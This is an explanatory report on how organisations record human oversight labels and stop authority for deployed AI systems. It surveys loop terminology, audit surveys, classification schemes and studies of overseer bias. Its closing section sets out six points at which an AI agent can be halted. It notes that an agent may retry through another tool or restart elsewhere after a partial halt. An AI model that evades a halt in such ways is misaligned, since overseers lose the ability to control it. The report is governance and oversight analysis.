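# Recording human oversight and stop authority for deployed AI systems

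## What are oversight models and stop authority, and why record them?

An oversight model is the arrangement by which people supervise an AI system. For example, a clerk might approve every letter the system drafts, or a controller might watch a screen and step in only when something looks wrong. Stop authority is the recognised right of a named role or body to order the system stopped. Companies and public bodies that keep lists of the AI systems they use can record both beside each system's name and purpose.

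Such a list is an inventory when the organisation keeps it for internal use, with set facts about each system. A public register is a published list, usually of systems that government bodies use. Because the two have different readers, they differ in content. For example, the night-duty engineer's telephone number belongs in an inventory but hardly in a public register. A provider develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, while a deployer uses the system under its own authority. A software firm that sells a tool for screening job applications is a provider, and the retailer that screens applicants with it is a deployer. A bank that builds and uses its own fraud detector is both provider and deployer.

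"Human oversight" has no single agreed meaning, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that checks how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a usable definition. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) says oversight means that at least one person actively monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene, so monitoring alone does not qualify.

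### The loop and its prepositions

Most descriptions of oversight rely on the image of a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, reaches a decision and acts on it. Four labels are common:

- Human in the loop: a person must act before the system's output takes effect. An email program drafts a reply, and nothing leaves until the user presses "send".
- Human on the loop: the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. A driverless shuttle follows its route while an attendant on board watches the road, within reach of the brake.
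- Human out of the loop: the system acts and nobody supervises the individual decisions. A spam filter deletes junk mail that no one ever sees.
- Human in command: people decide whether, when and for what purpose to use the system at all. A head teacher allows essay-marking software for homework and forbids it for final exams.

Civilian guidance now uses much the same wording. For example, AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* distinguishes between approving each decision, monitoring behaviour in real time, and, more broadly, shaping how an organisation uses and evaluates a system over the years.

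Phrases such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" were in military use well before they appeared in AI policy. The US Air Force's 2009 *Air Force UAS Flight Plan* (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft system), which looked as far ahead as 2047, predicted that humans would increasingly be "on the loop" rather than in it, monitoring the execution of certain decisions. The loop was the military's OODA cycle: observe, orient, decide, act. The plan predicted this shift because it expected machines to complete the whole cycle in micro- or nanoseconds. It also called for humans to keep the ability to override the system "instantaneously" during a mission. These two expectations are hard to reconcile, because nobody can veto a decision that is over in a nanosecond. A person on this kind of loop can break off the mission but cannot prevent an individual act.

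Campaigners against such weapons adopted the vocabulary and sharpened it. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons by the amount of human involvement. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon does so under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. The group counted a nominally on-the-loop weapon as "fully autonomous" if supervision was so limited that the human made no practical difference.

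Two days after that publication, on 21 November 2012, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its first public policy on autonomy in weapons, which used its own terms. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" corresponds to in the loop and its "human-supervised autonomous" to on the loop. Its "autonomous" corresponds to out of the loop but also includes human-supervised weapons. The department required designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Human Rights Watch asked whether a single operator in charge of a dozen on-the-loop weapons would meet that standard, and found no answer in the directive. The terms are still disputed. Tan wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) that no one agrees on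 what "autonomous weapons" means.

In Europe, the terms entered civilian policy through the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel that the European Commission set up in June 2018. The panel's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019 list three ways to achieve oversight: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. They do not include "out of the loop", which describes the absence of oversight.

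The High-Level Expert Group on AI also defined each of the three models, and it reused the definitions almost unchanged the following year in a self-assessment checklist, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). The checklist defines "on the loop" as the ability of humans to intervene during the system's design cycle and monitor its operation. This differs from the military usage in Human Rights Watch's definition, where the operator can override the machine while it acts. Read literally, the European definition doesn't require any means of interrupting the system while it runs, so a company could in good faith tick "human-on-the-loop" for a system that nobody there can stop. Organisations could also tick as many models as they thought appropriate. Anyone who designs an inventory has to fix the meaning of these terms before asking colleagues to choose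 among them, and finer classifications of oversight exist for that purpose. In this report, "on the loop" always includes the ability to intervene while the system is running.

### Overriding, halting, rolling back, retiring

"Staff can intervene at any time" is a common sort of assurance that can refer to at least four different acts. Suppose a city council runs a system that scores applications for housing benefit, pays the clear cases automatically and refuses others.

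Overriding a system means rejecting or reversing one of its outputs while it keeps running. For example, a caseworker might see that the system has refused a family by mistake and approve the payment. The system still scores every other applicant, including those affected by the same mistake.

To halt, or stop, a system or service is to interrupt its operation as a whole. Scoring and payments stop for everybody, applications pile up, and people have to take over the work or let it wait. The timing also matters, because if someone cuts the power in the middle of a payment run, some families may receive nothing and others may be paid twice once the run restarts. Engineers therefore aim for a safe state, in which the halted system does no further harm and leaves no dangerous task half done.

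Rolling back means replacing the current version of a system with an earlier one. If the council reinstalls last month's version, the service keeps running, but that version's faults return. This works only if someone kept the earlier version and the fault was introduced by the new one. If the problem is in the incoming data, the earlier version may behave just as badly.

Retiring the system means withdrawing it for good. The council ends the contract, decides what to do with the stored data, and settles how to handle appeals against decisions the system has already made. This takes weeks or months, so it is of little use in an emergency.

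The authority to perform these acts seldom rests with the same people. Any caseworker on shift may have the right to override a refusal, while senior management probably decides whether to retire the system. Halting is urgent, like an override, but it affects the whole service, like retiring the system, so it is the act for which an organisation most needs to decide in advance who is responsible.

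### The right to stop and the means to stop

Stop capacity is the technical means to carry out a halt, and its holder may be someone other than the holder of stop authority. In the council's case the head of the benefits department may have every right to suspend the system, yet the software runs on the provider's servers and she has no switch. The provider's engineer could shut the service down within a minute but has no business suspending a city's benefit payments. An effective halt needs both of them, and at three in the morning it needs each to know how to reach the other. (The places where somebody can apply a halt, from the model itself to a connection or a server, differ from system to system.)

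A bill in the US Congress separates the capacity to slow or stop an AI system from the authority to order it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced on 23 July 2026, would require the companies that build the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). Where a system can cause catastrophic harm, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order such a step, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the head of national intelligence. The bill covers only the most powerful systems, but the same division exists in far more ordinary ones.

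Sometimes the people who appear to oversee a system can neither change how it is used nor stop it. The EDPS cites the algorithm that Ofqual, the exams regulator, used in 2020 to standardise school-leaving grades based on each school's past results. About 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an External Advisory Group, but the group had no power to alter how the regulator applied the algorithm. An inventory entry that named this group as the human oversight would have misled readers about its power, even though the group did exist. If the entry had included a separate line for stop authority, whoever completed it would at least have had to name someone else or leave the line empty.

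Formal authority may also go unused. The EDPS observes that operators hesitate to depart from a system's recommendation because they fear the consequences if the recommendation later proves correct, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. A register entry won't remove that hesitation, although a clear written mandate might help operators feel less alone in the decision.

Checklists have been slow to distinguish oversight models from stop authority. In 2020, the High-Level Expert Group on AI asked organisations whether they had a "stop button" or a procedure to abort an operation safely, and sensibly kept this separate from its question about oversight models. But the question covers only the ability to stop, so an organisation can answer "yes" without having decided who may press the button.

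### What professionals know about their own systems

The case for recording oversight models and stop authority rests partly on common sense, since nobody wants to work out who is in charge during an emergency. Some survey evidence also supports it, most of it from one source. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT audit, security and governance practitioners, polled more than 3,400 practitioners worldwide and found that 56 percent did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32 percent believed it would take 60 minutes or less, and 7 percent believed it would take longer.

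Tested procedures were rare. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, a commentary on the same poll, reports that 12 percent of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. A further 39 percent did not know whether any documented process existed, according to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). The remaining respondents, about half, gave some other answer. Written policies were much more common, with 38 percent reporting a formal, comprehensive AI policy, roughly three times the share with a regularly tested process. However, the process question combines shutting down and overriding, which have little in common, so the 12 percent could include organisations that let staff reverse single outputs but have never rehearsed a halt.

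In an ISACA poll, 36 percent of respondents said humans approve most AI-generated actions before execution, which is close to having a human in the loop. Another 26 percent said people review selected decisions or patterns afterwards, and 11 percent said humans intervene only when alerted. One in five did not know how people oversaw AI decisions in their organisation. Asked who would bear ultimate responsibility for serious harm, 28 percent named the board or executives, 18 percent the chief information or technology officer, and 13 percent the chief information security officer, while 20 percent did not know. ISACA's releases contain no figure for who has the right to order a halt, which is a separate matter from who is answerable afterwards.

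The respondents were what ISACA calls "digital trust professionals", people in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology. A board would expect them to know the halt time, so it is significant when they do not. But they often do not run the systems themselves, and an auditor who cannot give the halt time may work with an engineer who can. "I do not know" is therefore poor evidence that a halt would be slow. ISACA treated it as such evidence in its release on the 681 European respondents, surveyed between 6 and 22 February 2026. Of these, 59 percent did not know the halt time and 21 percent put it at half an hour or less, from which ISACA suggested that in most organisations a faulty system could run unchecked for more than half an hour. The answers do not support that, because they describe what individuals know, and the poll counts people rather than organisations.

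The poll has other limits. The 32 percent who expected to halt a system within an hour were giving estimates, not times measured in a drill. The question covered only security incidents, so it leaves out systems that work as built but treat applicants unfairly. It is also unclear when the clock starts. For the people affected, halt time runs from the start of the fault until the system stops acting, including the hours before anyone notices, but respondents may well have counted only the minutes after the decision to stop. ISACA's releases give neither a response rate nor a sampling method. ISACA also has a commercial interest in the subject, since the same releases advertise its AI courses and three new AI credentials. Its chief global strategy officer, Chris Dimitriadis, said that the gap between deployment and governance is growing. The poll has no earlier halt-time figure to test this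 against, and one governance measure that can be compared improved, with the share reporting formal AI policies rising from 28 percent in 2025 to 38 percent.

Even after discounting for all this, a large share of the people who audit and secure AI systems could not say how fast their organisation could stop one, and many did not know whether a procedure existed. An inventory can fill that gap, and it can be more specific than the poll by recording a halt time for each system. An organisation with forty AI systems may be able to switch off its website chatbot in seconds but need a day to disentangle a pricing model from the ordering system behind it. According to ISACA, handling a real incident takes more than a policy. It also requires clear ownership, escalation paths, decision authority, fallback options and tested procedures. An organisation can write down the first four in an afternoon.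 Testing the procedures takes longer, but the recorded halt time is a guess until that has been done.

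## How are oversight arrangements classified, and what can the label hide?

An oversight label is a short phrase, such as "human in the loop", that stands for an arrangement of people, software and rules. Graded labels are older than modern AI. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risk of AI agents that organisations build in-house, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea machines remotely. Newer schemes differ mainly in whether they assign labels by what a person can do to the system's output, what role the user still has, or who watches the system and over what period.

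### What a person can do to the output

*Documenting Deployment with Fabric* (Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues, 2025) presents Fabric, a public repository of deployed AI systems that describes how people govern each one. The team built it by interviewing practitioners who develop, deploy or maintain such systems. Interviews lasted about 45 minutes, and in most of them one researcher asked questions while another drew a flowchart of the workflow, which the practitioner corrected on the spot. The team sent more than 80 invitations over five months and documented 20 systems, twelve of them in the public sector.

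Fabric classifies oversight by whether a human can affect the final output and, if so, by what actions. The researchers had expected three types of system: one with no oversight, one where people can edit the output, and one where they can only accept or reject it. Some workflows did not fit, because people who disliked an output changed the input data and ran the system again. The researchers settled on four levels instead.

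| Level of human oversight | What happens to the AI output | Systems | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | It is the final output | 4 | A tool that blurs people in street photographs |
| Conditionally autonomous | It can become final; otherwise a person decides | 4 | A telephone assistant that hands over calls it cannot answer |
| Human-approved | A person accepts it, rejects it, or changes the input and tries again | 5 | A credit tool whose recommendations loan officers review |
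| Human-led with AI assistance | A person may use it in a larger piece of work | 7 | A detector that marks areas of a chest X-ray for the radiologist who writes the report |

The interviews also turned up safeguards that do not depend on anyone checking an individual output. Jorgensen and colleagues call these institutional oversight and rank them by strictness:

- Ad-hoc practice: a developer or user decides case by case. One company simply chose the least restrictive setting of its supplier's sensitivity filter.
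- Organisation best practice: a team has a customary way of working, such as showing radiologists the high-risk scans first.
- Organisation policy: an internal rule requires something. One mental health service needs sign-off from a group of people with lived experience before a tool goes live.
- Industry standard: a profession or standards body sets the requirement, for example on the safety of digital health tools.
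- Regulation: the law requires it, as with data protection or limits on radiation.

Several of these can apply to one system at once. All four autonomous systems come under regulation, so the systems with the least human oversight have the strictest institutional oversight. This regulation may not make up for the lack of human oversight, because "regulation" in Fabric often means data protection law, which covers almost any system that handles personal data. One autonomous tool scores older people's physical risk. The only regulation in its entry is data protection, which can govern how a video of someone's exercises is stored but does little to ensure that anyone notices a wrong score.

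The conditional level is the hardest to read from its label. Jorgensen and colleagues explain it with an invented social media platform, where an AI system checks whether each post breaks the rules and gives its verdict a confidence score. If the score is above a set threshold, the platform removes the post without human review. Below the threshold, the post goes to a moderator. If the moderator considers it harmless, it stays up. If the moderator thinks it breaks the rules, a second moderator has to check it before removal. One system therefore runs under two arrangements, because the software can act alone above the threshold, but a moderator needs a colleague's agreement to remove a post below it.

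Whoever sets the threshold for removing posts without human review has more influence over the arrangement than whoever picks the label. Suppose the system flags 10,000 posts a day and automatically removes the 2,000 that score above 95 percent. If the platform lowers the threshold to 80 percent, the system might remove 7,000 posts without review, but its label would still be "conditionally autonomous".

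A car insurer in the repository uses the same design for real claims. Complicated claims go straight to staff and simple ones go to the AI system. The system automatically refuses a simple claim when it is highly confident that the claim should fail, and a claims analyst decides the rest. A refusal is therefore the only decision a customer can receive without human involvement, and the customer can appeal only afterwards. A reader would not expect this from the label "conditionally autonomous".

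The word "human" in these labels needs as much care as the word "autonomous". The mental health tool counts as autonomous because nobody edits the report it compiles from a patient's answers, yet a healthcare provider then goes through that report with the patient. Two chatbots, one for a local government and one for family court users, count as "human-led", but the human is the member of the public who types the question. A resident can ask again or request a member of staff, but someone who is trying to find out the rules will struggle to notice that the chatbot has misstated them. A telephone assistant that does much the same job is labelled only "conditionally autonomous". An official who copied these labels into an inventory would rank the chatbots above the telephone assistant for human oversight, with little apparent justification.

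Jorgensen and colleagues found Fabric's 20 systems largely through their own networks, so the counts cannot show how common each arrangement is. They also could not verify what practitioners told them, and they draw no conclusion about whether any of the oversight works. The repository is valuable for its flowcharts, which show details that the labels omit.

### What role the user has left

Fabric's test suits systems that produce one result at a time. An AI agent, meaning a system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as a web browser, may take dozens of actions before there is any final output to approve. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, therefore classify agents by the role of the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. In their view this is a choice that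 developers make, separate from how capable the agent is. To demonstrate it, they keep the same model, tools and request throughout (a user wants help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) and vary only the role:

1. Operator: the user plans and carries out the research. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request.
2. Collaborator: user and agent agree a plan and divide the tasks. The user can take over the agent's share at any time.
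3. Consultant: the agent plans and leads, and asks the user about preferences and expert matters. The user can pause it and request changes but may be unable to take over.
4. Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. It might need a password, or confirmation of the format of the final report.
5. Observer: the agent does everything. The user can read its activity log and press an emergency off switch.

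The overseer's options for dealing with a mistake narrow from one level to the next. An operator or collaborator can correct the work directly, while a consultant has to ask the agent to correct it. An approver can refuse a step, but only if the agent identifies it as one that needs approval. An observer can only halt the agent, so a vague record of who may halt it does the most damage at this level.

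Others who adopt the scheme can easily leave the off switch out of their descriptions. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* uses all five levels, but its one-sentence summary of the fifth gives the user only the ability to monitor. A company working from that summary could record "observer" for an agent that nobody can stop, and the entry would match the summary's definition.

The words "approver" and "consultant" in the scheme can also be misread. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so "approver" doesn't guarantee human approval. When several agents work together, one agent's approver may be another piece of software. In the same scheme, the human is the consultant and the agent leads. But *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a comparison of definitions and scales, includes one in which the AI is the consultant and acts only when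 a human calls on it. Two organisations could therefore record the same word for nearly opposite arrangements.

Such a label also goes out of date. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A certificate would hold only for a particular set of tools and working environment. For example, if the developer gave the agent a new tool that could alter a database, the certificate would need renewing, because the agent might now meet unforeseen situations that require approval.

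### Who watches, and over what period

Both schemes focus on the person closest to the system while it runs, but much oversight happens elsewhere and more slowly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that grew from a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. The framework separates the task, including the AI system and the people who use it, from the oversight of that task, and divides the oversight into at least three layers.

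In the real-time layer, people watch individual outputs and can modify, override or halt them before harm occurs. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient works in this layer. In the systemic layer, people review the system's behavior across many cases and then retrain or redesign it, as when a developer notices that its accuracy has drifted over several months. In the compliance layer, people enforce legal and contractual duties. A hospital's compliance officer might order retraining based on patient reports. People in every layer follow the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. The layers describe roles, so one person can hold several.

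This framework gives an organisation several job descriptions where the other schemes would give it one label. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for writing them, which they tried on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the exercise exposed a risk of "diffusion of responsibility" between two formally designated overseers, each of whom might assume that the other was checking. A one-word label would not have revealed this risk. However, a completed template runs to several pages for a single system, and an organisation with two hundred systems may be unwilling to complete one for each.

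### One hiring tool, several labels

The same hiring example shows how much the schemes differ. Applicants record video answers to interview questions. Software transcribes the answers and rates each applicant's fit for the job from 0 to 100 percent. A hiring manager uses the ratings to decide whom to interview in person but is free to ignore them. A technician tracks error rates and compares ratings across groups of applicants, and a compliance officer judges whether a reported problem counts as unfairness. The software is known to transcribe non-native English speakers less accurately when the sound is poor, which can lower their ratings.

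| Scheme | Label for the rating | Label for the invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Loop terms | On the loop, if the manager checks the ratings | In the loop |
| Jorgensen and colleagues | Autonomous | Human-led with AI assistance |
| Feng and colleagues | Observer | Operator |
| Gaube and colleagues | Manager, technician and compliance officer, each in a different layer | The same three people |

Some of these entries are debatable. Feng and colleagues wrote their scheme for agents, and a rating tool barely counts as an agent, so "observer" and "operator" are only the nearest fits. The larger disagreement is between the two columns, and it arises whichever scheme is used, because "the output" can mean the rating, which no person alters, or the invitation, which no applicant receives without the manager's involvement. Gaube and colleagues record that the AI "fully automates the applicant evaluation",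 but a human resources department could just as truthfully say that a human makes every decision.

If the company then adds a rule that automatically rejects any applicant rated below 30 percent, no person is in the loop for those rejections, even though the software is the same and the manager still chooses whom to invite. A single label for the system would be wrong about either the invitations or the rejections. The label must therefore apply to a type of decision (rating, inviting or rejecting), and a system with three types of decision may need three labels.

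The layered description also distinguishes overriding the system in one case from halting it altogether, a distinction that the other schemes' labels leave out. The hiring manager, who sees individual cases, can set aside one applicant's rating and judge that person independently, but cannot stop the rating software. Only the technician and the compliance officer can do that, and they mostly see aggregate figures and reports.

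### Do overseers catch errors?

Even a precise label describes only what the overseer is supposed to do, but legislators have often assumed that the overseer will do it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 policies on public bodies' use of algorithms. Some restricted decisions made by an algorithm alone, some stressed that officials must be free to depart from its advice, and others required "meaningful" human input. Green identified two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight the policies expect. Second, because the policies rely on this oversight anyway, they lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms and let vendors and agencies escape accountability for the harm.

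The policies have multiplied since. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes a human in the loop as fast becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government, from the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence to state bills. Part of the difficulty is that human overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through, as Green told the Financial Times in February 2025 in a remark reproduced by the Ford School (2025), where he teaches.

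Psychologists distinguish two ways an overseer can fail. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard the advice even when it is good. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes a large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that could detect both.

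The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, which stood for job performance. They also received money to invest and chose how much of the proceeds to return to the lender, which stood for repaying a loan. The team used these results to train two kinds of AI adviser. The "generic" adviser used gender and nationality, and came to favour men strongly and Germans to a lesser degree. The "fair" adviser used neither and was somewhat less accurate as a result. In the lending version, its accuracy was about 85 percent, compared with about 92 percent for the generic adviser.

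Then 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair adviser and a third had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed. The researchers told those with the generic adviser that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not measurably change how much people relied on the advice. Professionals were as likely to follow the generic adviser as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women. The fair adviser removed that preference, while the generic adviser led them to discriminate against women and Italians. The professionals did not follow either adviser closely. Even when the advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Most would have earned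 more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and they found that people overrode the fair adviser partly to suit their own preferences.

In this experiment, both groups with AI had the same oversight label because a trained professional saw the advice and an explanation of it, then made every decision. Yet one group ended up without gender discrimination and the other with discrimination against women. The difference came from the adviser, and someone reading an inventory could not have learned of it from the label. Because the professionals followed the generic adviser so loosely, their choices were still biased, but probably less so than if it had decided alone.

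An experiment at the University of Washington supports the same conclusion, though its participants followed the AI more readily. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants picked three of five candidates to interview in each of four rounds. The first round had no AI advice, and in the others the advice was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. The researchers simulated the AI to control its bias. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, and names and memberships signalled their race. Participants' choices mirrored the bias in the advice, and one remedy the team tried reduced it by 13 percent. The design may explain some of the difference from the European result. When candidates are equally good, participants have little besides the advice to base a choice on, whereas the European professionals could weigh education, income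 and interview scores. Both are laboratory studies with candidates known only on paper, and neither shows how recruiters decide after reviewing hundreds of applications in a month.

### Blame without control

Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control over what the system did. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish based the argument on case studies of well-known accidents and their press coverage, which show how blame can shift to an operator but not how often it does.

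Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can become symbolic and its staff scapegoats. Suppose, in their hiring example, that the rating software is found to have marked down non-native speakers for a year. The hiring manager's name is on every rejection, but the manager saw one applicant at a time, and a single low rating looks like the result of a weak interview. The technician had the group figures and the means to stop the software. An inventory entry that lists only the manager as "human oversight" would direct any investigation to the person who could do the least about the problem.

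Elish's point is therefore a reason to doubt that making overseers more answerable would fix the first flaw Green identifies. Sanctions for missing an error may well make a reviewer more careful, but they can't supply the time, information or authority the reviewer lacked, and they may make reviewers even more hesitant to depart from a recommendation.

### When oversight does improve outcomes

Green also discusses some evidence in favour of human oversight. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of suspected maltreatment to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when departing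 from it required a supervisor's approval. Unlike the laboratory participants, these staff had spoken to the caller and could consult the county's records, which gave them grounds for doubting a wrong score.

The reviewer's skill relative to the AI's also matters. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve performance where the people were better than the AI at the task, and to reduce it where the AI was better. This fits the European experiment, in which professionals who departed from a fairly accurate adviser mostly lost money by doing so. It also suggests that an oversight arrangement can get worse without anyone changing it. A reviewer who used to catch errors may begin to introduce them if the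 provider improves the model, or if staff get out of practice because the software does most of the work.

Gaube and colleagues derive a set of preconditions from such findings. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information reaches the overseers in time and they notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervention succeeds only if they have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a feasible action is available at that moment. Productivity targets that reward quick acceptance undermine all of this, as do long stretches of passive watching, which people are bad at. These conditions are more demanding than any of the labels. For example, a caseworker who approves 300 payments a day is in the loop by every definition but may meet none of the conditions.

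Thirteen professionals from the European experiment volunteered for follow-up interviews. They said they needed clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. They also tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report on the project, recommends written guidelines on overriding, a way for staff to justify each override, data for decision-makers on their own biases, and regular monitoring of outcomes. These recommendations are sensible, but the experiment tested none of them, so it is unknown whether they would have protected the women and the Italian applicants. The case for monitoring outcomes is the strongest, because a preference for men is almost invisible in one pair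 of applicants but obvious across a thousand pairs. This is a reason to have somebody in the systemic layer even where a person already approves each case.

Another reply to the critics is that oversight does more than catch errors. *Better Together*, an article on human oversight in the EU's AI Act, links oversight to fairness in several ways, and its idea of fairness includes accountability and empathy as well as the absence of discrimination. A family refused housing benefit may want somebody to listen to them and answer for the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. Experiments that score only accuracy or bias don't measure this benefit. But the official can provide it only with time to listen and the power to change the result, so this argument does little to justify a reviewer who routinely approves the software's decisions.

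Green proposes putting the burden of proof on public bodies. Before adopting an algorithm, a body would have to justify using one at all and produce empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. It could go ahead only if the public approved the justification through a democratic process. Green calls this institutional oversight, but it is far more demanding than Fabric's category of the same name, which includes even a developer's ad-hoc choice of threshold. The proposal would be slow and costly for a city with dozens of minor tools. It was also written for governments, and a private insurer has no equivalent public to ask for approval. The evidence requirement is easier to apply outside government. An insurer that lists its claims analysts as a safeguard could at least find out how many wrong recommendations they reverse.

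## Who can stop a deployed AI system, and at what point?

A single claims analyst can reverse a wrong recommendation, but halting the software itself can take several people in several companies. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examines who those people are and what each of them needs. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, distrusts the phrase "kill switch" because it suggests that engineers could solve the problem by building a reliable button.

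### What a stop needs

Perez breaks a stop down into four elements:

- Technical means: what someone can interrupt, at what place, how quickly, and with what risk of causing other harm. This is stop capacity.
- Authority: who may order the interruption, on what conditions and over whose objection. This is stop authority.
- Trigger: the evidence that justifies stopping.
- Standing: whose knowledge counts in deciding whether that evidence is real and sufficient.

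Trigger and standing are easy to confuse. On a modern train, smoke in the carriage is a trigger, and any passenger has standing to report it. But if the train is between stations, pulling the alarm only alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop or carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely. In 2013, at Holland Park on the London Underground, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm and saw no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

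People may also fail to stop a machine even when they can see the danger and have the means and authority to act. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, with a marked stop button beside them that anyone was allowed to press, before a transit employee halted the escalator. The man died ten days later.

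More dangerous machinery needs more elaborate shutdown arrangements. Cutting the power to a chemical plant during a reaction may release toxic gas, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order. After a 2012 refinery fire in Richmond, California, the state gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. This division is useful because the person who notices a danger may not be the right person to decide how to respond.

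Perez argues that with AI agents, the four elements are more widely divided among different parties. A customer may notice the harm, a manager at the deployer may have the authority to order a halt, and the computer running the agent may belong to a cloud company that knows neither of them. The law does little to connect these parties. Only seven of the forty laws, standards and company policies that Perez surveyed contain a binding requirement about stopping.

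### Six places to halt an agent

An AI agent consists of a model, which produces text, and a program, which turns some of that text into action. When someone asks a model to send an email, it produces only a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the message. The program is conventional software, so conventional measures can stop the agent whatever the model produces. For example, someone can revoke the program's password, close its account or cut its connection.

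Perez identifies six stop points. A halt at any one of them is partial.

| Stop point | Who usually controls it | What a halt achieves | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | No new output | Instructions the model has already issued |
| Tool connections | Deployer | The agent loses that tool | The program, which may retry or find another route |
| The program's server | Deployer or cloud company | The program ends on that machine | The model, for its other users, and the program if it starts again elsewhere |
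| The model's servers | Model provider | The model answers no requests | The program, with tool calls already under way |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | No access to computing hardware | Chips already in use, since export controls cover acquiring chips and not running them |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | The local equipment goes dark | Anything that runs elsewhere |

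Suppose a hotel group's agent orders food and linen from suppliers, and it begins ordering ten times the usual quantities. If the model provider cuts off the model, the agent composes no new orders, but the program may still send the forty already in its queue. If the hotel revokes the agent's password for the ordering site, those forty orders fail, but the agent may also have an email account and write to the suppliers directly. If the IT department shuts down the program's server, the agent can neither place orders nor send emails, unless the program automatically restarts on another machine. None of these steps recalls goods already on their way. Perez calls such effects the "blind spot" of stopping, because messages, payments and changed records outlast a halt at any of the six points.

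The tool connections are probably the best place for the hotel to start, because the hotel controls them and the agent can do harm outside its own program only through them. But disconnecting them works only if somebody knows every connection the agent has. If the IT department disconnects the ordering site but forgets the email account, the agent can still send emails.

For the hotel, stopping the model is much like stopping the model's servers. The same company usually controls both, and the program keeps running in either case, so in practice the hotel needs to know whom to telephone. An organisation that runs a downloaded model on its own machines is better placed because it controls all of the first four points.

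Stopping an AI system through its processors or power supply is of little use in an ordinary emergency. Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless someone keeps renewing a licence. No law currently provides for stopping a system in either way. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs that investigators would need, and in a shared data centre it could take down other customers' systems.

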